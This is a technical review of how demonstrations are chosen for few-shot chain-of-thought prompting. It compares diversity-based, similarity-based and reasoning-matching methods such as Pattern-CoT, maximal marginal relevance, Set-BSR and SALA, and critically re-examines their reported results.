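Yufeng Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to coverage, arguing that a set of examples with varied operations covers most of the reasoning paths a dataset needs. However, they infer this from accuracy and don't measure coverage separately.

One could easily have measured coverage roughly by counting the share of questions whose pattern appears among the chosen examples, because the program had already extracted the operations from a solution to every question. Four operations give 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible sequences of one to three steps, and eight examples can show at most eight of them. Those eight may still cover most questions if a few patterns are very common, but one can't tell that from accuracy.

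In the closest thing to a direct test, Yufeng Zhang and colleagues split the longer token lists for GSM8K and AQuA into the four basic operations and the remaining tokens, then clustered the solutions using only part of each list. Accuracy with the 7B model was generally lower than with the full list. They conclude that the partial lists don't cover enough of the task's logic. That is plausible, but changing the list also changes which examples are in the prompt. With only four or eight examples, replacing a few can change the score for unrelated reasons, such as the difficulty of the new questions. Comparing several random sets with equal numbers of distinct patterns would show how large that effect is.

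Their case study suggests a simpler explanation. The query asks for a vehicle's value last year, given that it is worth $16,000 this year, which is 0.8 of last year's value. With the Auto-CoT prompt, the model multiplied and answered $12,800. With the Pattern-CoT prompt, it divided and correctly answered $20,000. To find out why, they masked parts of each prompt, recalculated the probability of each word in the answer, and found that the model tends to follow a pattern that is very common in the examples.

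The same bias may explain the arithmetic results of Ye and colleagues. If so, varied examples can help without teaching the model anything new. But one query is weak evidence, and the two prompts also differed in whether the examples shown were correct. In one Auto-CoT example, the question is how many dozen books someone has, but the answer, 384, was not divided by 12. The Pattern-CoT examples are correct, and one converts cents to dollars by dividing by 100. The model may have done better because the Pattern-CoT prompt demonstrated division correctly.

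Operation tokens are a poor guide to strategy because, as with the quadratic problems, two strategies can require the same operations, and one strategy can require different operations. The tokens do sometimes distinguish strategies. For example, if five shelves of mysteries and four shelves of picture books hold eight books each, one can find the total by adding 5 × 8 and 4 × 8 or by calculating (5 + 4) × 8, and the tokens for the two methods differ.

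Grade-school problems like those in GSM8K allow few different strategies, so choosing solutions with different operations mostly means choosing different types of question. The results therefore support varying questions and operations, but they don't show whether demonstrating different methods for the same type of problem helps.

### How much does it matter whether the examples are correct?

Pattern-CoT never checks its examples, and many of them are wrong:

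| Dataset | Examples | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 8 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 5 |
| AddSub | 8 | 3 |
| AQuA | 4 | 4 |
| SingleEq | 8 | 2 |
| SVAMP | 8 | 6 |
| Coin flips | 8 | 3 |
| Dates | 8 | 1 |

On AQuA, the 7B model scored higher with examples chosen by reasoning pattern than with Auto-CoT, even though every chosen example was wrong. Yufeng Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn how an example approaches a problem, whether or not its answer is right.

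In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones. Across 12 models, this usually lowered performance by no more than five points. The demonstrations still showed which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to format an answer, which was apparently most of what the models needed. But the study used only classification and multiple-choice tasks, and its demonstrations contained no reasoning.

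A demonstration can do serious harm if its answer doesn't follow from its reasoning. Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues shuffled the questions, the reasoning or the answers among the handwritten demonstrations for MultiArith, so that the parts no longer matched. Accuracy was 91.7% with the originals, 73.8% with shuffled questions, 43.8% with shuffled reasoning and 17.0% with shuffled answers. The last figure is far below the 78.7% that the model reached with no demonstrations. Many of Pattern-CoT's wrong examples probably contain a mistake but still reach the answer that their steps imply, which would make them less harmful.

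Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, found that the effect of mistakes in demonstrations depends on the task. When they put false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 into demonstrations for Google's PaLM-62B, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 27.37% to 24.39%. In another task, the model judged whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, and the demonstrations checked whether the athlete and the activity belonged to the same sport. When the demonstrations named the wrong sport, accuracy fell from 93.67% to 46.02%. The false sums still show the model that it should calculate, while the false sports facts contradict the rule the demonstrations are meant to teach.

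Yufeng Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh to support choosing examples by pattern, but that work supports keeping patterns consistent. In it, a pattern is an equation or a recurring sentence structure. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh mixed several sentence structures in the sports prompt, accuracy fell from 93.67% to 79.01%. Demonstrations containing only equations were no better on GSM8K than demonstrations with no reasoning. Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh also call consistent patterns crucial in the later published study, *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (2023).

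These findings can be reconciled if format and operations have different effects. The solutions in a Pattern-CoT prompt all begin with the same phrase and state the final answer in the same way, so their format is consistent even though their operations vary. Also mixing equations, prose and tables in the prompt might cancel any accuracy gained from varying the operations.

The number of examples also matters. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports that demonstrations with invalid reasoning achieve over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar result with four or five demonstrations but not with 40. They swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division in GSM8K demonstrations but left the final answers correct. With 40 of these demonstrations, accuracy fell by half.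 Pattern-CoT's prompts, which have four to eight examples, may be short enough that many of their mistakes don't lower accuracy, but mistakes in a longer prompt built the same way might.

That experiment also bears on why Pattern-CoT works. The swap changes every operation but keeps the solutions equally varied, because solutions that had different patterns before still have different patterns afterwards. Varied operations therefore can't make up for wrong ones when there are many examples.

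### Newer models

Pattern-CoT appears not to have been replicated on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is on how much changes to demonstrations affect newer models. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered demonstrations while keeping them correct. For sentiment analysis, they replaced sentences like "I can say … that this film is wonderful" with negated versions and changed the labels to match. When they did this to all 32 demonstrations, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. The largest Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models were almost unaffected.

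Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to logic-problem demonstrations and shuffled their premises, leaving the reasoning and answers unchanged. On the hardest problems, altering all eight demonstrations lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 85.9% to 84.6% for Gemma-4-31B and from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. This doesn't test Pattern-CoT directly, because the changes affected the questions, not the operations. But the results suggest that Pattern-CoT's largest gains came from a model that is unusually sensitive to its examples, and that a large recent model would gain less.

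## When does diversity help more than semantic similarity?

Diverse demonstrations clearly help more than similar ones when a question needs several pieces that no single demonstration contains, as often happens when a model translates questions into database queries. The demonstrations must still be relevant to the question, since those chosen mainly for their differences do much worse on that task than nearest neighbours. On grade-school arithmetic, diverse and similar demonstrations do about equally well, and in reading comprehension, random demonstrations do about as well as diverse ones.

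### Trading relevance against redundancy

Nearest-neighbour selection scores each demonstration separately, so it can fill a prompt with near copies. Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998 for ordering documents and writing summaries, chooses items one at a time and subtracts a penalty for repetition. Ye and colleagues apply it to demonstrations. At each step, they add the candidate d with the highest value of

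λ × S(q, d) − (1 − λ) × max S(d, t)

Here q is the query, S is a similarity measure, and the maximum is over the demonstrations t already chosen. Setting λ = 1 gives nearest-neighbour selection, and when λ = 0 the query has no effect.

Suppose the prompt already contains demonstration A. Candidate B has a similarity of 0.85 to the query and 0.95 to A, while candidate C has a similarity of 0.6 to the query and 0.2 to A. With λ = 0.5, B scores 0.425 − 0.475 = −0.05 and C scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so C goes into the prompt. B scores higher only if λ is above 0.75.

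Xiao and colleagues analysed a similar rule in their regression model, but it uses the average similarity to the chosen demonstrations instead of the maximum. If a candidate duplicates one of four chosen demonstrations and has nothing in common with the other three, its redundancy is 1 by the maximum but only 0.25 by the average. Near copies can therefore be selected more easily under the average.

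Ye and colleagues tried seven values of λ with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, and eight demonstrations per prompt. The tasks were GSM8K, multiple-choice commonsense questions (ECQA), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI):

| Task | λ = 1 (similarity only) | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0 (diversity only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
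| Arithmetic | 66.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 65.9 | 63.5 |
| Commonsense | 75.9 | 75.6 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Inference | 75.6 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 75.5 |

A rough balance of diversity and semantic similarity worked best on all three tasks. Choosing demonstrations for diversity alone scored 63.5 on arithmetic, slightly below the 64.6 for random demonstrations in a separate comparison.

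The gain from balancing is 1.5 points on arithmetic, and it may be smaller. Ye and colleagues write that their sweep over λ used one pool of 512 demonstrations, yet its results for λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 are identical to the averages they report elsewhere for four pools. The scores for different values of λ may therefore not be fully comparable. In another test on one pool, they shuffled the demonstrations in each prompt five times. Arithmetic accuracy averaged 68.6 with nearest neighbours and 69.4 with maximal marginal relevance, and the reported spreads were 0.7 and 1.0. The commonsense result is more convincing, because accuracy rose from 75.4 to 77.8 with spreads of 0.5 and 0.7.

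Similarity accounts for most of the improvement of maximal marginal relevance over random selection. With text-davinci-002, random demonstrations scored 48.8 on arithmetic, nearest neighbours 52.0 and maximal marginal relevance 52.8. The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the penalty for repetition. On the inference task, code-davinci-002 scored 74.8 with nearest neighbours chosen by embeddings, but 81.6 with those chosen by the probability the model assigned to the query given the demonstration. This 6.8-point difference is much larger than any gain from maximal marginal relevance in these comparisons.

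### Queries made of several parts

Diversity first produced large gains in semantic parsing. Gupta and colleagues compared ways of choosing demonstrations on SMCalFlow-CS, a dataset of calendar requests, using OpenAI's Codex and eight demonstrations. Nearest neighbours scored 54.7. The method of Levy and colleagues, which predicts the pieces of program a request needs, scored 66.3, and Set-BSR, which covers the query's tokens and needs no training, scored 75.7.

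The differences are larger when the test requests combine familiar pieces in new ways. On that version of the dataset, nearest neighbours scored 11.9 and Set-BSR 61.2. This 49-point gain is the largest in the paper, but not all of it comes from choosing demonstrations as a set, because ranking them one at a time by the same token matching raised accuracy to 31.5. Averaged over all the semantic-parsing tests, Codex scored 53.4 with embeddings, 61.2 with token matching and 70.3 with Set-BSR, so nearly half of the average gain came from a better similarity measure.

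The benefit also depends on what the demonstrations cover. Gupta and colleagues ran the same kind of set selection with BM25, a standard score for matching words. On queries with new combinations, covering single words lowered accuracy from 52.8 to 49.5, while covering sequences of up to four words raised it from 51.0 to 60.2. A single word such as "and" is probably little help in working out what the program has to do, whereas a longer phrase may correspond to one of the program's parts.

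Outside semantic parsing, choosing demonstrations as a set rather than ranking them separately brought little or no benefit. On GSM8K, Codex scored 68.1 with separately ranked demonstrations and 67.4 with Set-BSR, though both beat selection by embeddings (64.0) and random selection (60.6). On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, Set-BSR cut the accuracy of the small GPT-Neo model from 90.9 to 61.5. Gupta and colleagues explain that Set-BSR selects demonstrations only to cover the remaining parts of the query, so it can add ones that have little to do with the query as a whole. Classifying a film review also doesn't require the model to assemble an answer from a list of parts.

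An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do In-context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, studied similarity, diversity and complexity together. They found that demonstrations for queries with new combinations should be structurally similar to the query, different from each other, and individually simple. In their account, diversity therefore supplements similarity. Xiao and colleagues cite their work for the risk that selecting for diversity retrieves demonstrations too unlike the query.

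### Four selection methods on nine datasets

The broadest comparison of the two principles is the set of experiments that Xiao and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, three open models from 2024. They compared four ways of choosing demonstrations:

- random selection;
- similarity, which picks the nearest neighbours of the query;
- a mixed rule, which gives equal weight to similarity and to difference from the demonstrations already chosen;
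- a mostly diverse method, which first builds a varied subset of 100 demonstrations and then picks the query's nearest neighbours from that subset.

Each score is an average of ten runs. For the similarity and mixed methods, the runs differ only in the order of the demonstrations, and for the other two they differ in the random seed. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations:

| Dataset | Task | Random | Similarity | Mixed | Mostly diverse |
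| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 91.31 | 94.13 | 92.75 | 91.50 |
| ARC-Easy | science questions | 84.72 | 86.10 | 85.83 | 85.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | commonsense questions | 71.15 | 72.54 | 72.57 | 71.17 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic | 82.24 | 81.99 | 81.74 | 82.14 |
| GSM-Plus-Mini | altered arithmetic problems | 66.90 | 65.30 | 66.12 | 66.92 |
| GeoQuery | database queries | 12.50 | 62.79 | 71.14 | 33.79 |
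| SQuAD | reading comprehension | 75.95 | 73.51 | 73.28 | 75.66 |
| SciQ | reading comprehension | 74.00 | 72.70 | 73.87 | 74.47 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps more on more challenging tasks. The best support comes from GeoQuery, where the mixed rule beat similarity by 8.4 points, or about 23 of the 280 test queries. The gain did not shrink with model size, at 8.3 points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 10.9 for the 70-billion-parameter one. But the mostly diverse method scored only about half as much as similarity. GeoQuery requires programs in a specialised format that the model doesn't already know, so unrelated demonstrations don't show it the pieces it needs to write them.

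The GSM8K scores, by contrast, all lie within half a point of each other, and each method's standard deviation over the ten runs is also about half a point. That deviation comes only from reordering or redrawing the demonstrations. The test has 1,319 questions, so a different sample of questions would move a score near 82% by about one point. No method wins consistently across the other two models either. On GSM-Plus-Mini, the mostly diverse method beat similarity by 1.6 points with Llama but lost to it with Gemma and Mistral.

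Xiao and colleagues also tried taking one demonstration from each cluster of questions, much as Auto-CoT does. With four demonstrations on GSM8K, this scored higher than selecting by similarity by 1.9 points for Llama and 1.0 for Gemma, but 5.4 points lower for Mistral. Clustering gives every query the same prompt, so one poor choice of demonstration affects the entire test.

In reading comprehension, random selection did better than similarity on both datasets and about as well as the mostly diverse method. The mixed rule scored no higher than similarity on SQuAD. These results look more like a disadvantage of similar demonstrations than an advantage of varied ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama provides better evidence for diversity itself on SciQ, where the mostly diverse method scored 77.75, compared with 75.67 for similarity and 75.51 for random selection. With eight demonstrations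 the order was the same, at 78.37, 76.70 and 76.56.

### Demonstrations from a different source

Levy and colleagues argued that similarity loses its advantage on out-of-distribution queries. Xiao and colleagues tested this by taking demonstrations and queries from different datasets, or from differently constructed parts of one dataset.

GeoQuery can be split so that test queries need program templates that are missing from the pool, need longer programs, or combine familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways (a split called TMCD). These are the results for CodeLlama-34B with four demonstrations:

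| Split | Similarity | Mixed | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 63.57 | 72.50 | 8.9 | 25% |
| TMCD | 42.05 | 48.18 | 6.1 | 11% |
| New templates | 43.51 | 56.72 | 13.2 | 23% |
| Longer programs | 30.23 | 44.55 | 14.3 | 21% |

The mixed rule helped on every split, but whether it helped more under a shift depends on the measure. Xiao and colleagues use relative improvement, which is the gain divided by the score for similarity-based selection. It rises from 14% on the standard split to 47% for longer programs, partly because the starting score is much lower. As a share of the errors that remained with similarity-based selection, the gain is no larger under any shift than on the standard split.

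The other shifts had smaller effects. When Llama-3.1-8B classified SST-2 film reviews after seeing demonstrations from the same dataset, similarity beat the mixed rule by 93.9 to 92.4. With Amazon shopping reviews as demonstrations, similarity lost its advantage, but the mixed rule led by only 89.6 to 89.5, or one review in the 1,000 tested. With these demonstrations, the mostly diverse method was the worst for Llama, at 86.6, but the best for Gemma-2-9B.

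For mathematics, Xiao and colleagues used test problems from PRM800K, which are harder than those in GSM8K, and took the demonstrations from either dataset. They tested four models with four and eight demonstrations, which makes eight results per method. The averages they print are too high, because they divided the sums of eight scores by six. These are the corrected averages:

| Source of demonstrations | Random | Similarity | Mixed | Mostly diverse |
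| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM800K, same as the queries | 46.4 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K | 47.6 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 48.2 |

The error inflates every average by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. Similarity beat the mostly diverse method by about two points when the demonstrations came from PRM800K, but lost by about 0.9 points, or between four and five of the 500 problems, when they came from GSM8K. The mostly diverse method was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all eight used the same problems.

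This fits the idea that similarity helps only if the pool contains something relevant. It is weaker evidence that variety itself is useful, because the mixed rule did no better than similarity and the mostly diverse method beat random selection by only 0.6 points. The results also differ greatly between models. When the demonstrations came from PRM800K, the mostly diverse method beat similarity by 3.5 points with Llama-3.1-8B and four demonstrations, but trailed it by 5.6 points with Gemma-2-9B.

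### Harder queries

Xiao and colleagues then asked whether diversity helps more on the harder questions within one dataset. They fine-tuned each model on the dataset's training questions and called a test question easy if the fine-tuned model answered it correctly without demonstrations. For SQuAD, they used the fine-tuned Gemma model to sort the questions for both models, because fine-tuning Llama had worked poorly.

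On GeoQuery, the mixed rule beat similarity by about 5 points on easy questions and 11 on hard ones, but the models had made more mistakes on the hard questions, so there was more to gain. The mixed rule removed 21% of the remaining errors on easy questions for both models. On hard questions, it removed 25% for one model and 22% for the other, so by this measure they benefited only slightly more.

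On SQuAD, the mixed rule did slightly worse on easy questions but better on hard ones, where it gained 3.7 points with Gemma and 0.75 with Llama. The percentages are consistent with a split of 865 easy and 135 hard questions, so these gains amount to five more correct answers for Gemma and one for Llama.

### Is there a benefit beyond coverage?

Coverage plausibly explains the gains on GeoQuery. Xiao and colleagues argue that it can't explain the results on reading comprehension, where random demonstrations beat similar ones without systematically covering anything. They propose that diversity also directs a capable model towards the general skill the task requires.

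Their own results with a single demonstration point to another explanation. A prompt with one demonstration can't have any variety, yet random demonstrations already beat similar ones on SQuAD:

| Model | Lead of random over similar, one demonstration | Lead with four demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Most of the lead that diverse selection has over similarity-based selection with four demonstrations is therefore already present with only one, when there are no other demonstrations for it to differ from. Something about the demonstrations chosen for similarity must make them less helpful individually.

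Xiao and colleagues suspect that the passages contain distracting material, and that similar demonstrations draw the model's attention to it. To test this, they had DeepSeek-R1 remove text that was irrelevant to the answer. One version trimmed both the demonstrations and the test passages. The other trimmed only the demonstrations according to the paper's text, but only the test passages according to the table's caption, so the first version is easier to interpret. The text and caption also give different figures for how much of the material DeepSeek-R1 kept (about half or a third).

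With four demonstrations, trimming everything raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 2.6 points with similarity selection, 2.1 with the mostly diverse method and 1.0 with random selection. The mostly diverse method's lead over similarity narrowed from 2.2 points to 1.6. Xiao and colleagues conclude that coverage works better with clean passages, but that diversity has a further benefit, perhaps from showing different sentence structures or styles of argument.

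The first half of that conclusion is plausible. With one demonstration, trimming eliminated Llama's gap, with similarity scoring 69.9 and random selection 69.7. But they didn't measure how varied the sentence structures were, so their explanation for the remaining lead is a guess. The model might instead confuse the query's passage with a similar one in a demonstration and copy a name or date from the wrong passage. Trimming would reduce that risk without removing it, because two short passages about the same subject can still contain similar names. Choosing demonstrations on different subjects would avoid the problem, even if they were alike in every other way.

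Xiao and colleagues also argue that diversity helps more when there are more demonstrations. They varied the weight α on similarity in the mixed rule from 0.1 to 1, and compared average accuracy for the lower and higher halves of that range. With eight demonstrations on SQuAD, the lower weights beat the higher ones by 1.0 points for a small Llama model and 0.8 for a small Gemma model. With four, the lower weights did slightly worse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model can form a more general idea of the task from eight varied demonstrations. A simpler possibility is that eight near neighbours repeat each other more than four do. The pattern doesn't hold for every task, since on SST-2 the small Llama model benefited more from similarity with eight demonstrations than with four.

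A better similarity measure can also provide some of the benefit of diversity. Xiao and colleagues tested a "cheating" embedding that uses the correct answer to the query. For GeoQuery, it records which of 52 program keywords the answer contains. With this embedding, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 79.6 with nearest neighbours and from 70.4 to 84.3 with the mixed rule, so the mixed rule's advantage fell from 9.3 points to 4.7. About half of the original gain may thus have come from compensating for embeddings that missed information relevant to the query. The other half remained even with a measure based on the answer's own keywords, which is good evidence that redundancy itself lowers accuracy on this task.

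### Newer comparisons

Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, try to cover the topics a query requires. Their method, TopicK, trains a small network to predict the topics of each question. It favours demonstrations on topics that the query requires, that earlier demonstrations haven't covered, and that the language model knows poorly. They compared it with ten or so alternatives on six datasets of question answering and sentence inference, none of which involves mathematics. These are results for GPT-4o-mini with five demonstrations:

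| Dataset | Random | Similarity | Similarity with diversity (CEIL) | Set-BSR | TopicK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.01 | 69.21 | 69.75 | 70.18 | 70.88 |
| Sentence inference (QNLI) | 77.89 | 82.47 | 85.02 | 85.53 | 86.54 |
| Medical questions (MedMCQA) | 64.24 | 70.34 | 71.16 | 71.72 | 72.44 |

All three methods that consider the set of demonstrations as a whole beat plain similarity, but similarity alone provides more than half of TopicK's gain over random selection on each dataset. To isolate the effect of redundancy, Kweon and colleagues ran TopicK without tracking which topics earlier demonstrations had covered. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell by 1.8, 1.0 and 1.7 points on the same three datasets.

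Kweon and colleagues also tested SciQ, but their result for similarity was the opposite of Xiao and colleagues'. Similar demonstrations beat random ones by 6.3 points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 0.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Xiao and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer, so it didn't need facts from the demonstrations. Kweon and colleagues' example is a multiple-choice question without a passage, where a similar demonstration can supply a missing fact. The question asks what organisms that mainly eat plants are called, and one demonstration selected by TopicK asks what herbivores mainly eat, which almost gives away the answer. Covering topics in this way adds knowledge to the prompt rather than more ways to reason.

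Kato, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Affinity and Diversity*, measured both properties inside Llama 3 8B rather than with a separate embedding model. They identified the attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) that most strongly links the end of the query to the correct labels in the demonstrations, and compared the vectors it uses for the query and for the labels. Across ten classification datasets, accuracy tended to be higher when the labels' vectors were closer to the query's. Diversity also predicted accuracy, but they measured this by how well a flexible curve fit the data, and such a curve can fit well even where accuracy falls as diversity rises. They analysed random sets of demonstrations and didn't build a selection method, so the study can't establish that increasing diversity improves results.

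### What these studies vary

Almost all of these methods compare questions. Ye and colleagues leave the explanations out of their similarity measure because the query's explanation isn't available when they choose demonstrations, and Xiao and colleagues use the answers only in the "cheating" test. The selected demonstrations vary partly in topic and, in GeoQuery and the calendar requests, also in query structure, which corresponds closely to the program's operations. None of the experiments varies the reasoning strategy while keeping the question the same.

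Selection rules that measure redundancy by the similarity between questions tend to reject varied strategies for the same problem. Suppose the prompt already has a demonstration that finds the minimum of x² − 4x + 7 by completing the square, and the pool also contains a solution to the same problem that uses the derivative. The questions are identical, so their similarity is 1 and the derivative solution gets the largest possible redundancy penalty. A problem about the maximum height of a thrown ball would get a much smaller penalty, even if its solution also completed the square.

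## Is it better to match the query's reasoning than to vary it?

Models have scored two to three points higher, on average, with demonstrations that seem to need the same reasoning as the query than with demonstrations chosen for varied questions. The studies that found this didn't test demonstrations with varied reasoning. Matching also requires guessing what reasoning the query needs, and a varied set can be safer when that guess is unreliable.

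Supporters of matching choose demonstrations that resemble the query in reasoning rather than topic. Suppose the query asks how much Emma has left if she starts with $100, spends $8 a day for a week and then withdraws as many $5 bills as she can. A useful demonstration might ask how many toys are left over when a factory packs them in boxes of eight, because both questions need a remainder. On this view, a demonstration with different reasoning wastes space or misleads the model. Pattern-CoT also compares operations, but it does so to choose demonstrations that differ from each other.

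### Naming the skill first

An, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, had GPT-3.5 describe the skill that each question needs, such as joining two tables and counting the different values in a column. They then selected the demonstrations whose skill descriptions were most similar to the query's. On Spider, a set of database questions, one OpenAI model scored 72.8 with demonstrations chosen by similarity between the questions themselves, 74.6 with maximal marginal relevance and 77.1 with skill descriptions. Choosing by the correct answer, which a real system can't see, scored 78.6. On GSM8K, their only mathematics test, skill descriptions gave a smaller gain over text similarity (71.0 against 69.9).

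Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, had GPT-4 name the skill behind each training problem in MATH and merge about 5,000 names into 117. For each test problem, GPT-4 picked one skill from the list and received random demonstrations with that label. It scored 53.9%, compared with 50.3% when the demonstrations came from the same broad topic, such as algebra. The difference is about 180 problems in 5,000, too large to be chance. But a label like "understanding of triangles" describes a narrower topic more than a strategy. Yet for small models, *AdaptMI* (2025) reports largely similar accuracy with fixed, random and skill-based demonstrations.

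### Matching operations in order

Ma, Jiang and Huang (2025), in *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning*, compare the whole sequence of steps in each demonstration with the query's. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B to break a question into operations from a fixed list of 13. For example, finding the keyword that appears in the most papers requires selecting the papers, looking up their keywords (an operation called "project"), counting the papers for each keyword ("group") and taking the largest count ("superlative"). A demonstration qualifies if its entire sequence matches the start of the query's sequence. The prompt presents the qualifying demonstrations from fewest operations to most, as an easy-to-hard curriculum.

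Often more demonstrations qualify than the prompt allows, so Ma and colleagues tried four ways to choose among them. These are average accuracies over five datasets of arithmetic and commonsense questions:

| Choice among qualifying demonstrations | Average number used | Easy-to-hard order | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest first | 6.38 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Hardest first | 6.02 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
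| At random | 6.42 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| At most one per difficulty level | 2.74 | 72.4 | 69.7 |

(The paper prints 70.11 for the last figure, but its five scores average 69.7.)

Ma and colleagues call the last option "prioritize diversity" and credit its success to the variety of the demonstrations. But these demonstrations all follow the query's sequence of steps from the beginning and differ only in how many steps they include. For the keyword question, one might show the first two steps, another the first three, and another all four. Since the demonstrations vary in difficulty but not in approach, the result supports matching at least as much as variety.

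The role of ordering is also uncertain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the easy-to-hard order raised the score of the one-per-level option from 65.9 to 71.6, a gain of 13 questions out of 229. Chance probably accounts for part of this gain, because the prompts averaged only 1.8 demonstrations, so some must have had just one and could not be reordered.

The best of the seven rival methods averaged 70.1, Auto-CoT 69.4 and random selection 67.5.

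### How SALA works

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, replace both the fixed list and the exact matching:

1. A language model reads every training question and proposes new operations if the original 13 aren't enough. For GSM8K, these include "modulo", which takes a remainder, and "algebra", which sets up and solves an equation.
2. A program removes operations with overlapping names. A language model then rejects any that duplicate an existing operation or combine several of them.
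3. A language model converts the query and every training question into sequences of operations from the longer list.
4. An embedding model turns the description of each operation into a vector of length 1. Identical operations are at distance 0, and no two are further apart than 2.
5. Dynamic time warping measures how well the query's sequence matches each training question's.
6. The best matches go into the prompt, shortest sequence first.

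Dynamic time warping is an old technique from speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. It pairs every item in one sequence with at least one item in the other, without going backwards, and one item may pair with several in a row. If D(i, j) is the distance between the query's i-th operation and the demonstration's j-th, the lowest total cost of aligning the sequences up to that point is

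γ(i, j) = D(i, j) + min{γ(i−1, j), γ(i, j−1), γ(i−1, j−1)}.

For sequences of m and n operations and a best alignment with k pairs, the similarity is

1 / (1 + min(γ(m, n)/k, 1)).

It is 1 for a perfect alignment and never falls below 0.5.

### An alignment by hand

In one of the paper's examples, the query is a problem in which Alice buys a $50 dress and a $30 bag and pays 8% sales tax. Its sequence of reasoning steps is select, project, select, project, then three arithmetic steps. In one possible demonstration, the price of a black-and-white drawing is given and colour costs 50% more. Its sequence is select, project, arithmetic, arithmetic. Another demonstration only adds the prices of two cars, and its sequence is select, project, select, project, arithmetic.

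Suppose that "select" and "project" are 0.4 apart (an invented figure). The best alignments are then:

| Query | Drawing problem | Distance | Car problem | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| select | select | 0 | select | 0 |
| project | project | 0 | project | 0 |
| select | the same project | 0.4 | second select | 0 |
| project | the same project | 0 | second project | 0 |
| arithmetic | first arithmetic | 0 | arithmetic | 0 |
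| arithmetic | first arithmetic | 0 | the same arithmetic | 0 |
| arithmetic | second arithmetic | 0 | the same arithmetic | 0 |

The drawing problem has an average distance of 0.4/7 ≈ 0.06 and a similarity of about 0.95. The car problem has a similarity of exactly 1.

Ji and colleagues instead report that time warping selects the drawing problem, and that Llama3-8B then adds the tax and correctly answers $86.40. They report that the exact-matching rule selects the car problem, and that the model then leaves out the tax and answers $80. But their formulas rank the car problem first whatever the distance between "select" and "project". The same conflict appears in their other example of time warping, so neither example explains why the method works.

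The calculation also exposes a weakness in the measure. Time warping ignores repeated operations, and "arithmetic" covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A problem that subtracts a discount can therefore perfectly match one that adds a tax. Pattern-CoT's symbols would at least distinguish subtraction from addition.

### SALA against diverse selection

Ji and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K, SVAMP (simpler arithmetic problems), CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. Their diversity baseline, DPP-BERT, uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members are relevant to the query but unlike each other. These are averages over the four datasets:

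| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80.37 | 81.78 | 87.39 |
| Nearest neighbours (TopK-BERT) | 80.34 | 82.69 | 89.78 |
| Relevance and diversity (DPP-BERT) | 79.39 | 82.14 | 89.18 |
| Problem-solving logic | 80.97 | 83.09 | 89.68 |
| SALA | 82.76 | 85.23 | 91.42 |

SALA beat diverse selection by 3.4, 3.1 and 2.2 points. Diverse selection also did slightly worse than plain nearest neighbours with every model. SALA's gains are uneven, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it beat nearest neighbours on GSM8K by 0.18 points, or two or three questions.

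This comparison doesn't settle whether matching is better than varying, because the two methods differ in more than whether they seek variety. DPP-BERT compares the text of questions, while SALA compares operations. A fair test would use SALA's sequences to build one set of demonstrations that matches the query and another that covers different sequences, but Ji and colleagues didn't run that test.

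Their other results show that scores depend on how the reasoning is described. With only the 13 original operations and exact matching, Llama3-8B averaged 80.62 and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.34, barely above random selection. Adding either the new operations or time warping raised these averages to about 82.2 and 83.5. The problem-solving logic method did worse here than in its own paper, beating random selection by only 0.6 points with Llama3-8B.

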